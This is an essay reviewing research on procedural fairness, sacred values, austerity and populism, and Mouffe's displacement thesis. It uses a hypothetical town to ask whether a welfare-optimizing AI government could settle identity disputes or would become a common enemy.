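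On this account, B's residents would learn something about their standing from an AI's courtesy only if they saw the AI as representing a group they belonged to. Later studies support this condition. Heather Smith, Tyler and colleagues (1998) found that how an authority treated people was more strongly related to their sense of their own worth when the authority came from their own group. Yuen Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996) studied an organization whose employees came from several ethnic groups. Employees who identified with the organization judged conflicts with their supervisors mainly by how the supervisors had treated them. Those who identified strongly with their ethnic group and only weakly with the organization cared more about what they had got out of the conflict. A fair procedure might therefore satisfy mainly the B residents who already feel that the town is theirs.

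### Experiments with AI decision-makers

Some of the most detailed evidence about AI comes from two experiments about judges. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man called John, who was refused a refund for a camera, denied bail or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. A human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent, made the decision. The descriptions also varied in whether John had a hearing and whether the reasoning was easy to follow or too complex to explain simply. In the hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions.

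Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 and gave the algorithm 0.47 points less than the human on average. A hearing and understandable reasoning each added about 0.3 points. A second experiment with 5,086 people used only the bail case and found a gap of 0.58 points, with the same benefits. It found no clear evidence that a hearing raised the human judge's rating more than the algorithm's. An algorithm that offered a hearing and understandable reasoning scored about as well as a human judge who offered neither.

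Chen and colleagues also estimated why people preferred the human. Only 2 percent of the gap came from a belief that the algorithm gave John less of a voice, and 12 percent from a belief that it understood him less well. Doubts about its thoroughness accounted for 27 percent and about its accuracy for 29 percent. These estimates rely on assumptions the researchers could not test, but they suggest better performance might remove much of the objection. The participants were also onlookers, and people may care more about being understood when they are the ones facing jail.

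An AI government could narrow the gap by explaining its decisions. For *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed letters to 4,250 people in Germany. The letters rejected a refugee's request to move, a mother's application for daycare and a student's application to university. Some carried an official's signature, and others stated that the decision was fully automated. When a letter gave no reasons or only general ones, people rated the human decision about half a point fairer on a seven-point scale. When a letter explained how the rules applied to the particular person, the difference fell to about 0.2 points.

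Such explanations might work less well for the emblem. The mother in the study learned that the daycare centres she had chosen were full, which implies nothing about her worth. B's residents would learn from an equally specific letter that A's emblem had won because A has more people who care about it.

Job seekers' preferences give some support to Lind and Tyler. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems. Adding a human decision-maker made people 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system, almost as much as cutting rejections of qualified applicants from 30 to 10 percent. The right to have a human review a rejection added 16 points, and an explanation added 13.

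Applicants valued a review about as much in systems that made few mistakes as in systems that made many. If they valued it only because it corrects mistakes, they should have valued it more where mistakes were more common, so Wang and colleagues think people may value procedure partly for its own sake. But the descriptions did not say how well the reviews worked, and some applicants may have wanted a review available without thinking about how often they would need it. The result also does not show that applicants would have valued a review by another AI as much.

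In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment about redistributing money, more than 60 percent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker. Participants still rated the humans' decisions more favourably, and their ratings depended mostly on their own interests and ideas of fairness.

### Whether people feel heard by an AI

People can feel that an AI has understood them even when they know it is an AI. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, describe an earlier experiment that varied who wrote a supportive reply and who readers believed had written it. AI replies generally did better, but people felt less heard when they believed that an AI had replied. When readers were told the true source, the two effects cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by an AI and by a human.

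*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose between empathy from a human and from an AI. In three of them, participants imagined situations such as a father's sudden death and picked a reply from a deck of cards marked "human" or one marked "AI". In the fourth, 148 people described their own experiences and later received replies written for them. Participants chose humans 57 to 62 percent of the time, but the AI replies made them feel more heard, by 0.2 to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, in the three studies that measured this separately.

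These results count against a simple version of the by-product argument. Although the researchers had instructed the AI to be caring and the participants knew they were reading an AI's words, the words comforted them. But the human replies came from strangers, and a close friend might have done better. Comfort is also only part of what B's residents want. Residents who complain about the town hall expect a reply to change something, whereas a grieving person does not. If the AI answered every complaint with great sympathy but left A's emblem as the only one up, the residents might feel heard at first but eventually feel mocked.

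Putting a human in charge of the AI's recommendations may satisfy people without solving the problem. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 7,651 participants. When a human judge consulted an algorithm but kept the final say, the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges disappeared, even if the judge barely examined the recommendation. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. If the town appointed a mayor who signed whatever the AI proposed, many residents would apparently be satisfied.

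But the arrangement closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants and only partly among Black liberals. This may be because people whose group has often been mistreated by human judges find a human signature less reassuring. If so, the mayor would reassure A's residents more than B's, unless B had a real share in choosing the mayor and the mayor had real power to overrule the AI.

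## Whether material benefits settle conflicts over identity

A welfare-optimizing AI government should be good at making people better off, whatever its other failings. Whether this would calm a dispute like the one over the town hall depends on the dispute's cause. If people quarrel over symbols because they are poor, insecure or badly served, better incomes and clinics should gradually make them lose interest in the symbols. If they quarrel over who belongs and who ranks above whom, the same benefits should make little difference, and offering them in return for dropping a claim may cause offence.

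One side in such disputes is often also poorer, so to tell the two theories apart, researchers have to offer a benefit to some people and not others, or find places where a government raised or cut benefits while little else changed.

### Offering money for peace

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) took the first approach. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises that the researchers asked about, but only some held what psychologists call a sacred value, which is one they would refuse to trade however much their people would gain.

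By this test, 46 percent of the settlers held a sacred value, because they thought it was never permissible for Jews to give up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54 percent treated both Jerusalem and the right of return as sacred. (The right of return is the refugees' claim to go back to their former homes in what is now Israel.) Around 80 percent of the refugees regarded that right as sacred. The others objected strongly to compromise but did not rule out that a large enough benefit might justify it.

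Each participant then reacted to a hypothetical peace deal. A third of them, chosen at random, read about a bare compromise. Another third read about the same compromise with a material benefit added, and the rest about the compromise with a symbolic concession from the other side. These are three of the six sets of deals:

| Participants | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
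| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally renounces its sacred claim to the West Bank |
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for a century | Palestinians renounce the right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for a century | Israel renounces its sacred claim to the West Bank |

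As an economist would expect, the added benefit made participants without a sacred value less angry about the deal and less inclined to support violence against it, but it made those with a sacred value angrier and more supportive of violence. In other versions, settlers and refugees read that their people would be able to live in peace and prosperity, and this also backfired. A welfare-optimizing AI government would be making the same kind of offer if it promised group B a prosperous town in exchange for giving up its emblem.

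Symbolic concessions worked much better. Among students with a sacred value, an Israeli concession cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by 48 percent. If 30 percent would have reacted that way to the deal alone, about 18 percent would do so with the concession added. Among settlers, a Palestinian concession cut the odds of intense support for violence by 75 percent, which would lower the share from 30 percent to about 10 percent. Among refugees, an Israeli concession cut the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack by 48 percent.

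These concessions had no practical value. The settlers' deal already said that Israel would take in no refugees, so the Palestinians were renouncing something they would not have received anyway. Participants also did not become more confident that the deal would succeed. They seem to have cared that the other side was also giving up something it held sacred. A sacred value therefore need not have infinite worth. People who refuse to set a price on such a value may still accept its loss in return for a similar loss on the other side.

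The deals in the experiment were hypothetical, and Ginges and colleagues recorded only what people said they felt or would support. They also do not report odds for the added benefits that can be compared with those for the concessions, so it is hard to judge how large the backlash was. The evacuation of Gaza in August 2005 suggests that behaviour can be milder than survey answers. Israel offered its roughly 8,000 settlers there compensation and then sent in the army. Some barricaded themselves in synagogues, but the evacuation took only about a week, and no one died in fighting between settlers and soldiers. But many settlers remained bitter for years, so neither the money nor the army had resolved the conflict for them.

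### Later tests of the backfire effect

Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, repeated the test with 1,418 Iranians, of whom 14 percent thought that Iran should not stop developing nuclear energy however great the benefits. Participants read about a deal in which both Iran and Israel gave up their nuclear energy programmes. Some versions added $40 billion for Iran, and others a threat of further sanctions if it refused. Among the 14 percent with this sacred value, the reward and the threat both lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. The researchers also asked whether the deals seemed misleading, and suspicion did not explain the result. The other participants reacted to all the deals in much the same way, so the money did not persuade them either.

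A parallel experiment asked 579 people about nuclear weapons. Almost the same share held a sacred value (75 people, or 13 percent), but neither money nor threats backfired. The researchers think this is because Iranians connected nuclear energy, more than weapons, with sovereignty and respect. However, 75 people are too few for a strong test. The participants in both experiments were also unusual, since the researchers recruited them online and more than 80 percent were men.

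The Iranian case also shows that a value can become sacred quickly. The nuclear programme was a recent issue, unlike Jerusalem, and Dehghani and colleagues note that Iran's leaders had defended it in religious and historical language. The emblem in a town hall dispute could become sacred too if local leaders spoke about it in similar language for long enough. An AI's measurement of the residents' willingness to compromise might be correct one year and useless a few years later.

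Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes similar reactions among students at Islamic schools in Indonesia and in an earlier study of 75 Iranians. Atran and Axelrod argue in *Reframing Sacred Values* that people get angry because they take a material offer for a sacred value as an insult. This reaction ruled out a deal in the earlier calculation about compensating group B. Atran still holds in *What Sustains Wars* (2025) that such offers tend to backfire. But Atran and Ginges took part in the Israeli-Palestinian, Iranian and Indonesian research, so the effect needs more independent testing.

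In *Contested Ground*, a separate team (Manekin, Grossman and Mitts, 2018) used survey experiments to distinguish Israeli Jews' intangible attachment to the West Bank from attachment based on money or security. They also found that a substantial share were attached for intangible reasons, including supporters of centrist parties as well as the far right. Such attachment makes a negotiated settlement harder for any Israeli government, but the study does not show that offering money would make people angrier.

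Some psychologists call sacred values "pseudo-sacred" because people in experiments give them up when the stakes are high enough, for instance to save many lives. Atran replies that fighters in real wars have sacrificed their lives and even their families for such values. Each side may be right about different people. Material considerations can also matter more when they involve a loss. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts*, a 2021 study of Israelis, found that information about what they would lose if the conflict continued influenced their attitudes more than information about what peace would bring. But one of the losses that could change the minds of non-religious Israelis was a threat to their country's democracy, which is not really a material loss.

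### What happened when governments cut benefits

The strongest evidence for the optimizer comes from elections. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, the economist Thiemo Fetzer (2019) studied the British government's welfare cuts after 2010. Local spending per person fell by 23.4 percent in real terms over five years, with the sharpest cuts in the poorest areas. One set of reforms cost the average working-age adult £914 a year in Blackpool, a poor seaside town, compared with £177 in the City of London.

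Fetzer compared changes in voting between places that lost a lot and places that lost little. He estimated that the cuts raised support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union, by between 3.5 and 11.9 percentage points, depending on the election. Support for UKIP was closely linked to support for Leave, so he calculated that Leave's share in the 2016 referendum could have been at least 6 points lower without austerity. Leave won by 3.8 points, so a drop that large would have given Remain the win.

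Fetzer also followed individuals over time. One reform, the "bedroom tax", reduced housing benefit for tenants of social housing who had a spare room. Affected households fell behind with their rent and moved towards UKIP. Because they moved after losing the money, it is harder to argue that they had always been inclined to vote for UKIP.

In *Brexit wasn't caused by austerity, and here's the proof* (2018), the political scientists McKay and Bailey object that support for UKIP is only a rough guide to support for Leave, and that the estimates based on the 2014 European election imply a smaller effect on the Leave vote, of 2 to 5 points. UKIP also started to court poorer and less educated white voters after 2010, and these voters may have wanted a party like it all along.

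In *Debunking myths on links between austerity and Brexit*, a reply to critics, Fetzer (2019) says he found no sign that UKIP had targeted the areas with the deepest cuts, though he admits that the data are imperfect. He attributes 6 to 11 of Leave's 52 percentage points to austerity, and about 35 to people who had opposed EU membership for much longer. By these figures, austerity explains at most about one Leave vote in five. That was enough to decide a close referendum, but most Leave voters would still have voted Leave without the cuts.

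The pattern extends beyond Britain. Baccini and Sattler (2020) found that austerity in Western countries since the early 1990s increased support for populist parties in regions with many low-skilled and manufacturing workers but had little effect elsewhere.

### What happened when governments gave more

Evidence that cuts cause anger does not prove that new benefits will calm it. Albanese, Barone and de Blasio (2022), in *Populist voting and losers' discontent*, tested this more directly in Italy. Regions with income per head below 75 percent of the EU average qualify for much larger EU grants. The researchers compared municipalities on either side of the border between the southern regions that qualified and their neighbours that did not. In the 2019 version of the paper, they report that the two groups were alike in population, economy and earlier voting, but that municipalities on the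 qualifying side received about €125 more per person each year.

They gave each municipality a populism score based on how authoritarian and how hostile to elites its voters' chosen parties were. The grants lowered the score for the 2013 election by about 5 percent in the 2019 version and 9 percent in the published one. A municipality that would otherwise have scored 40 out of 100 would have scored about 38 by the first estimate and 36 by the second. The score fell only because voters chose parties that were less hostile to elites, and the parties' authoritarianism did not change.

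The grants may also have made people less politically active instead of more content. In a column for VoxEU, the same researchers report that the grants lowered turnout by 9 percentage points, and that populist parties lost votes but other parties gained none. Some angry voters may have stayed at home. People who stop voting have not necessarily reconciled with their opponents, so an AI government could be wrong to count fewer complaints as a success.

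In *Paying Off Populism*, Gold and Lehr (2025) applied the same 75 percent rule to European Parliament elections in up to 27 countries between 1999 and 2019. They found that the extra grants reduced the far-right vote by about 2.5 percentage points and left the far-left vote unchanged. Surveys also showed more trust in democratic institutions in regions that received the grants. Three different methods all pointed towards a lower far-right vote, which makes this stronger evidence than a single Italian election. But far-right parties won about a fifth of the vote in the average region in 2019, so the grants would have removed only a small part of their support.

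Gold and Lehr also discuss a study by Riccardo Crescenzi and colleagues, who compared parts of Wales that received large EU grants with similar areas nearby and found that, on average, the grants had no effect on the Brexit vote. The grants did reduce hostility to the EU where they had improved the job market. People may care less about how much a government spends than about whether the spending changes their lives.

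Redistribution can also change what people vote about. According to *Cushion or Catalyst?* (2018), a paper on European voters, economically vulnerable people are less likely to support the radical right in countries that redistribute more. But views on immigration influence votes more in those countries, and even people with fairly moderate views on immigration are more likely to vote for the radical right there. One possible reason is that generous benefits make people ask who is entitled to them. The same policy could therefore reduce one cause of conflict and strengthen another.

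### The case for status

In *Status Threat, Not Economic Hardship, Explains the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018), the political scientist Diana Mutz argued that threats to status, a person's or group's standing relative to others, explained the US election better than money did. She used a survey that interviewed about 1,200 Americans in both 2012 and 2016. People whose finances had worsened were no more likely than others to move towards Donald Trump. People who moved towards Trump tended to have become more favourable to some groups dominating others, or to feel closer to the Republican candidate than before on trade, immigration and China. Mutz concluded that many white, Christian and male voters feared losing their dominant position in the country and in the world.

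The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed Mutz's data in *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018). He objected that opinions on trade and immigration don't measure concern about status alone. A factory worker may oppose trade with China because he wants his country to be dominant, or because he expects to lose his job. Morgan concluded that the data were consistent with economic interests mattering at least as much as status. Mutz replied that people's views on trade usually have little to do with their own jobs or incomes. Her reply weakens the objection, but her questions about personal finances would largely miss people's worries about their town's economy or their children's prospects.

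*Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support*, a 2025 study, adds that Mutz examined only one election in one country, and only financial changes over four years. A man whose family has been getting poorer for decades might be no worse off in 2016 than in 2012. Mutz's result therefore counts against the idea that a recent loss of income drove people to Trump, but it provides little evidence about the effects of long-term decline.

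Experiments can vary the threat to people's status without changing their finances. *Conspiracy mentality, subclinical paranoia, and political conservatism* reports that white Americans tend to favour more conservative policies when researchers draw their attention to the prospect of becoming a minority. Some participants may still imagine more competition for jobs, however.

Noam Gidron and Peter Hall tried to connect the economic and cultural explanations in *The Politics of Social Status* (2017). They used surveys from 20 developed democracies that asked people to place themselves on a ladder from the bottom of society to the top. Those who placed themselves lower were more likely to support the populist right. In many of the countries, men without a university degree had also moved down the ladder relative to others since 1987. Gidron and Hall think that both economic and cultural changes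 lowered these men's status, as industrial jobs disappeared and society came to value other groups more. But the surveys show only a correlation, and populist politicians may also persuade their supporters that society looks down on them.

In *The Declining Middle* (2020), Thomas Kurer suggests that traditional welfare policy may be a poor remedy for right-wing populism, a more worrying conclusion for an AI government that maximizes welfare. He followed workers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland whose routine jobs were becoming rarer. The populist right gained mainly among those who kept such jobs but saw their position in society slipping, rather than among those who fell into poverty. Unemployment benefit does not help the workers who drove this gain, because they still have jobs.

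### Why money and standing are hard to separate

Work provides standing as well as income, as Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb showed in *Changing Identity* (2014), a study of Germans approaching retirement. People who had been unemployed for a long time became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they still had no work and their daily lives had changed little. On average, retiring from a job did not change people's life satisfaction. The researchers think this is because society expects people of working age, but not pensioners, to work, so retirement ended the shame of being unemployed. A government that replaced every lost wage would not restore the standing that came with the job unless people also stopped looking down on the unemployed.

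People can also take benefits as a sign of how much they matter to the government. Fetzer found that British people who lost benefits became more likely to say that public officials did not care and that they had no say in what the government did. An Italian study by Leonardi and Fregoni (2024) found that populist voting was significantly related to hospital closures but only weakly related to the cost of losing a job. A closed hospital means a longer journey in an emergency, but residents may also conclude that the state has given up on their town. Neither study can show how much of the anger was about the material loss and how much was about feeling disregarded.

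A benefit can even lower its recipients' standing. Sascha Becker and colleagues, whom Albanese and colleagues quote, found no link between EU grants and the Leave vote, and speculated that voters might see the money as "a handout and a symbol of foreign dependence". People might see the same sum as a right if every citizen received it, but as charity if only one group did. So paying only B's residents could raise their incomes but also confirm A's belief that B lives at A's expense.

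Voting patterns cannot settle whether identity or money motivates voters. Poor people may vote for a party that promises lower taxes because they care more about identity than money, or because feeling that they have lost out economically has made them more willing to gamble. Economists including Tabellini have modelled the second possibility, in which such voters choose a risky candidate even if that candidate offers them less redistribution.

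Governments that have calmed conflicts over identity have often provided both wealth and recognition. South Tyrol, a mainly German-speaking province that Italy annexed after the First World War, suffered dozens of bombings in the 1960s. In 1972 Italy gave the province wide autonomy, with equal status for German and a share of public jobs for each language group. South Tyrol later became one of the richest parts of the country, and the violence died out. There is no way to know whether money alone would have had the same effect, but many German speakers would probably have regarded prosperity without language rights as a bribe to become Italian.

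### How much a successful government could remove

Material benefits have had real but modest measured effects. On these estimates, EU grants reduced the far right's support by about an eighth in the regions that received them, and avoiding austerity would have prevented at most a fifth of the Leave vote. The extra grants in Italy came to only about 0.7 percent of annual income per head. A very capable AI government could offer far more than these programmes did, and larger benefits might have larger effects. But Baccini and Sattler found that austerity produced populist votes mainly in vulnerable places, which suggests that benefits would reduce populist voting less as fewer people remained vulnerable, and would do little more once everyone was secure.

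Prosperity is probably better at preventing violence than at ending disputes. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), James Fearon and David Laitin found that civil wars were much more likely to begin in poor countries than in rich ones. Once they took income into account, ethnically diverse countries were no more prone to civil war than others. They think poverty matters mainly because poor states have weak police and armies, so the peace of rich countries does not prove that their citizens are satisfied. In Quebec's 1995 referendum, after decades of prosperity, the campaign for separation from Canada was peaceful but still won 49.4 percent of the vote.

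A government that was very good at providing welfare could therefore expect to remove grievances that come from poverty or insecurity but are expressed through identity. It would probably also win over some people who dislike the other group's emblem but do not hold their own sacred. It could not satisfy two groups that each wanted to rank above the other, because raising everyone's income leaves their ranks unchanged. It would also have to be careful with people who hold a sacred value, because offering them more material benefits might make them angrier.

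The part that remained might not be permanent. In the experiments by Ginges and colleagues, symbolic concessions from the other side softened some of the most determined opponents of compromise. A's residents could make such a concession by publicly giving up their claim that the town belongs to them because their ancestors founded it. They would lose no income, and B's residents might value the concession more than a new clinic. The AI could propose the exchange and work out its terms, but it could not give up the claim on A's behalf.

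## How an AI government could become the common enemy

When a welfare-optimizing AI government cannot settle a dispute, the people involved may turn against the government itself. Mouffe's displacement thesis is a theory of how this happens to human governments. According to the thesis, when parties stop offering a real choice, people's passions persist and attach to something more dangerous.

### From consensus to anger at the establishment

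Mouffe set out the thesis in her inaugural lecture and developed it in the one she gave in 2018. It runs as follows:

1. The main parties of left and right come to agree on the biggest questions. Mouffe's example is their agreement that there is no alternative to neoliberal globalization. Elections still change who governs, but they change little else.
2. Passions lose their democratic outlet, because people who want something different have no party to identify with. Mouffe quotes the Indignados, Spanish protesters who said that they had a vote but no voice.
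3. People identify instead with a nation, a religion, an ethnic group or a moral cause.
4. Opponents become enemies. The centre parties have declared the fight between left and right over, so they treat anyone who rejects the consensus as evil rather than mistaken. People can argue with an opponent who is mistaken, but they only want to get rid of an evil one.
5. Anger turns on the establishment. A populist party tells voters that the elites have taken their power away and promises to give it back.

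Mouffe calls the starting point post-politics. In a 2013 interview, EUROPP's *Five minutes with Chantal Mouffe*, she said that most European countries were already there. A welfare-optimizing AI government would go further by removing the choice voters still have under post-politics, which is to replace one centrist party with another.

The thesis implies that passions must find another outlet if they are blocked, but people may also just lose interest. Mouffe herself lists apathy and low turnout among the effects of consensus. If a quiet electorate and an angry one both count as evidence for the thesis, she needs to explain when to expect each, and she doesn't.

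### Austria, the Netherlands and Italy

Mouffe's 2003 lecture mentions Austria and the Netherlands only in passing, as places where right-wing populists had just suffered setbacks, but Austria fits her thesis well. The Social Democrats and the conservative People's Party governed together from 1987 to 2000, and the far-right Freedom Party, led by Jörg Haider, rose from about 10 percent of the vote in 1986 to 27 percent in 1999. It then entered government, quarrelled internally and fell back to 10 percent in 2002. The two main parties resumed their coalition in 2007, and by 2017 the Freedom Party had recovered to 26 percent.

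In the Netherlands, Labour governed with the free-market liberals from 1994 to 2002. Pim Fortuyn campaigned against this coalition and against Islam. An activist murdered him nine days before the election of May 2002. His new party still won 17 percent of the vote, but it collapsed within a year. Mouffe correctly predicted that such setbacks would not end the populist right's challenge. Geert Wilders's party came first in the Dutch election of 2023, and the Freedom Party came first in Austria's in 2024.

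But other things were happening in both countries. *Systemic Challengers in Europe and the U.S* attributes the change in Austria's party system to the end of the Cold War, entry into the European Union in 1995, globalization and other causes. The United States is an awkward case for Mouffe, because its two main parties were further apart in 2016 than they had been for decades and a populist won anyway. She could reply that both parties had long agreed on free trade. But parties always agree on something, so if any agreement counts as a consensus, no election could count against her thesis.

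Italy offers a closer comparison with an AI government, because unelected experts have led it twice since 2011. During the debt crisis that year, the economist Mario Monti formed a cabinet without party politicians, and both the centre-left and the centre-right supported it in parliament. The Five Star Movement attacked both sides and won about a quarter of the vote at the next election, in 2013. Italy was in a deep recession and Monti had raised taxes and cut pensions, so voters had material reasons to be angry.

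The second case is harder to explain that way. Mario Draghi, a former central banker, became Italy's prime minister in 2021 and governed during a strong recovery from the pandemic. Nearly every party joined his government. The only large one that stayed out, Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy, went from 4 percent of the vote in 2018 to 26 percent in 2022. Much of this gain came from other right-wing parties that had supported Draghi, so Italians had not suddenly moved to the right. Under a fairly successful government of national unity, voters who wanted an opposition had only one large party to choose.

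### What studies of voting have found

Researchers can test parts of the thesis by comparing many elections. In *What explains mainstream party decline across Europe?*, Spoon and Klüver (2019) used surveys covering more than 100,000 votes in 30 elections across 16 countries, and measured how far apart the mainstream parties' manifestos were on a left–right scale. When these parties moved closer together, their supporters became more likely to switch to a party outside the mainstream.

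Of the people who switched, however, 36 percent went to communist parties, 26 percent to green parties and only 13 percent to nationalist parties. These figures include people who switched for reasons unrelated to convergence, and the elections took place between 2001 and 2013, before several nationalist parties had their greatest successes. Still, the figures suggest that many dissatisfied voters found another party with a programme, the sort of democratic outlet that Mouffe says consensus removes.

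Spoon and Klüver counted only the voters whom mainstream parties lost. Cohen, Krause and Abou-Chadi, in *Comparative vote switching*, also counted those they won back, using 156 elections in 18 West European countries. For each extra unit of convergence, on a scale spanning about four units, mainstream parties lost another 0.86 percent of the electorate to radical and green parties and gained another 0.29 percent from them, a net loss of about 0.57 percent. Cohen and colleagues estimated an 87.5 percent probability that convergence causes any net loss, which they regard as only limited support.

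They found one clear exception, which was that the mainstream right lost voters to the radical right when the main parties converged. The mainstream left's decline had no systematic link to convergence. This is nearly the reverse of what Mouffe's account suggests, since she puts much of the blame on social democrats who abandoned working-class voters.

The thesis better explains how people become attached to parties. Grant and Tilley (2023), in *Why the left has more to lose from ideological convergence than the right*, used surveys from 71 elections in 20 countries and found that people who saw the main parties as similar were less likely to feel close to any of them, even when the nearest party's position was just as close to their own. For an average German voter in 2013, the chance of feeling close to one of the two biggest parties rose from about a third to about two thirds as the perceived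 distance between the parties went from its minimum to its maximum. Mouffe's theory predicts this, since on her view a "we" needs a "they", but a theory in which voters only want a party that matches their opinions does not.

People who already love a party may exaggerate how different it is, so Grant and Tilley also ran an experiment in Germany in 2019. Some participants read about policies on which the parties had converged, and others about policies on which they had moved apart. Among earlier supporters of the Social Democrats with little interest in politics, those who read about convergence were about 1.2 points less attached to the party, on a four-point scale, than those who read about the parties moving apart. There was no effect among supporters of the centre-right. But Social Democrats who read only basic facts about the parties were about as weakly attached as those who read about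 convergence, so clear differences may strengthen attachment rather than convergence weakening it.

Mainstream parties sometimes try to win voters back by adopting the radical right's positions. *Does accommodation work?* (Krause, Cohen and Abou-Chadi, 2022) found no evidence that this reduces the radical right's support. The result fits Mouffe's view that an established party has to offer people something else to identify with, though it isn't a direct test of her thesis.

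These studies support the claim that voters are less loyal to parties that are similar, and give some support to the claim that voters then leave. There is much less evidence that those voters usually turn to nation or religion, and none of the studies measured whether people had come to see their opponents as enemies. Economic conditions seem to matter too. Across more than 350 elections in 22 democracies, anti-system parties did best when the main parties had converged and the economy was shrinking. A capable AI government would remove nearly all party competition over policy, but it might keep the economy growing. If anti-system parties need both conditions to do well, such a government could stay fairly safe from them until its first serious recession.

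### Whether A and B would unite against the machine

In the invented town, the anger could unite Groups A and B against the AI, or lead each to accuse it of serving the other.

Groups that want opposite things from an AI government could still unite against it, if Freud was right that shared hatred can bind people together. In 1970 the political scientist John Mueller used a similar idea to explain why American presidents tend to lose popularity. He argued that each decision alienates a different minority, and eventually those minorities add up to a majority.

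Suppose the town's AI makes one decision a year that permanently alienates 5 percent of the residents who still support it. After n years its support is

0.95ⁿ

which is 60 percent after ten years and 49 percent after fourteen. Every one of those decisions may have raised total welfare. An elected council would probably have lost office by then, and its successor would have started with fresh goodwill, but the AI's losses keep adding up. In practice some people forgive, and an AI that measured resentment could try to win them back. The example shows only that a government can choose well every time and still end up with most people against it.

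Psychologists have found some evidence that machines can bring human groups together. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020), Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray report six studies with 3,312 participants. In the first, people who worried more about robot workers worried less about human outsiders. In later studies, participants who were reminded of the growing number of robot workers expressed less prejudice and were more willing to accept members of other races and religions as leaders or relatives. In an economic simulation, participants divided pay more equally between human groups when robots were part of the workforce, apparently because the robots made them think of all humans as one group.

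All six studies come from one team, and the robots in them were workers rather than rulers. Other research points in the opposite direction. Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz (2020) found that people who were more concerned about automation had more negative views of immigrants. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) found that Western Europeans whose jobs were more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to vote for the radical right.

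The findings are compatible if a robot's strangeness makes other humans seem familiar, while losing a job to a robot makes people compete harder with one another for the jobs that remain. An AI government that kept everyone's income secure would avoid much of this competition, so A and B might be more likely to see each other as fellow humans, and therefore to see the AI as the outsider.

### Whether each group would accuse it of serving the other

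People who care strongly about a dispute tend to see even-handed treatment as biased against them. In a 1985 study, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed students the same television reports about a massacre in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought they were biased in its favour. If the town's AI displayed both emblems, A's residents might likewise think it was favouring the minority, while B's residents might see bias in which emblem was placed on the left.

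Americans already argue about whether AI systems are politically biased. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge political answers from 24 language models. Participants thought nearly all the models leaned left, and Democrats often agreed with Republicans about this. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid what he called "woke AI". Accusations of bias would matter far more against an AI that governed, setting taxes and choosing emblems, which none of these systems does.

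Whether the town unites against the AI or divides over it may depend on how evenly the AI's unwelcome decisions fall on the two groups. If both groups regularly lose, they have a common complaint. If A wins most disputes because it is larger, A's residents have a reason to defend the AI, and B's residents will see it as serving A. The AI would then become something like a symbol of group A's identity.

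### A government that nobody can vote out

Adversaries in Mouffe's sense can lose an election, go into opposition and win a later one. Britain pays its leader of the opposition a salary. Under a welfare-optimizing AI government, no opposition waits to take over, and no election can remove the ruler. People who are tired of its policies can ask it to change them, try to change W, or try to abolish the government.

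People in the town could therefore hardly oppose the government without also opposing the system of government. Someone in a democracy can detest the prime minister and remain loyal to the constitution, but someone in the town who wanted a different ruler would have to want a different constitution, and the AI's supporters could easily call that person an enemy of good government. This resembles the fourth step of Mouffe's thesis, except that nobody has to give up on party competition first, because the town is designed without it.

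European monarchs also risked becoming their subjects' common enemy. Those who kept their thrones mostly did so by handing power to elected ministers, whom voters could blame and dismiss. An AI government could copy this by holding a vote every few years on whether to keep the AI. The vote would be a real outlet for anger only if people still knew how to govern without the AI. If no human had drawn up a budget or negotiated a compromise for thirty years, residents might dislike the AI intensely and still be afraid to remove it.

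### The American backlash of 2026

The closest thing to a broad alliance against AI has formed in the United States, where AI does not govern. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that 26 percent of voters felt positive about AI and 46 percent felt negative. The public debate already suited Mouffe's theory, since much of it in 2025 was about humans versus machines, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*.

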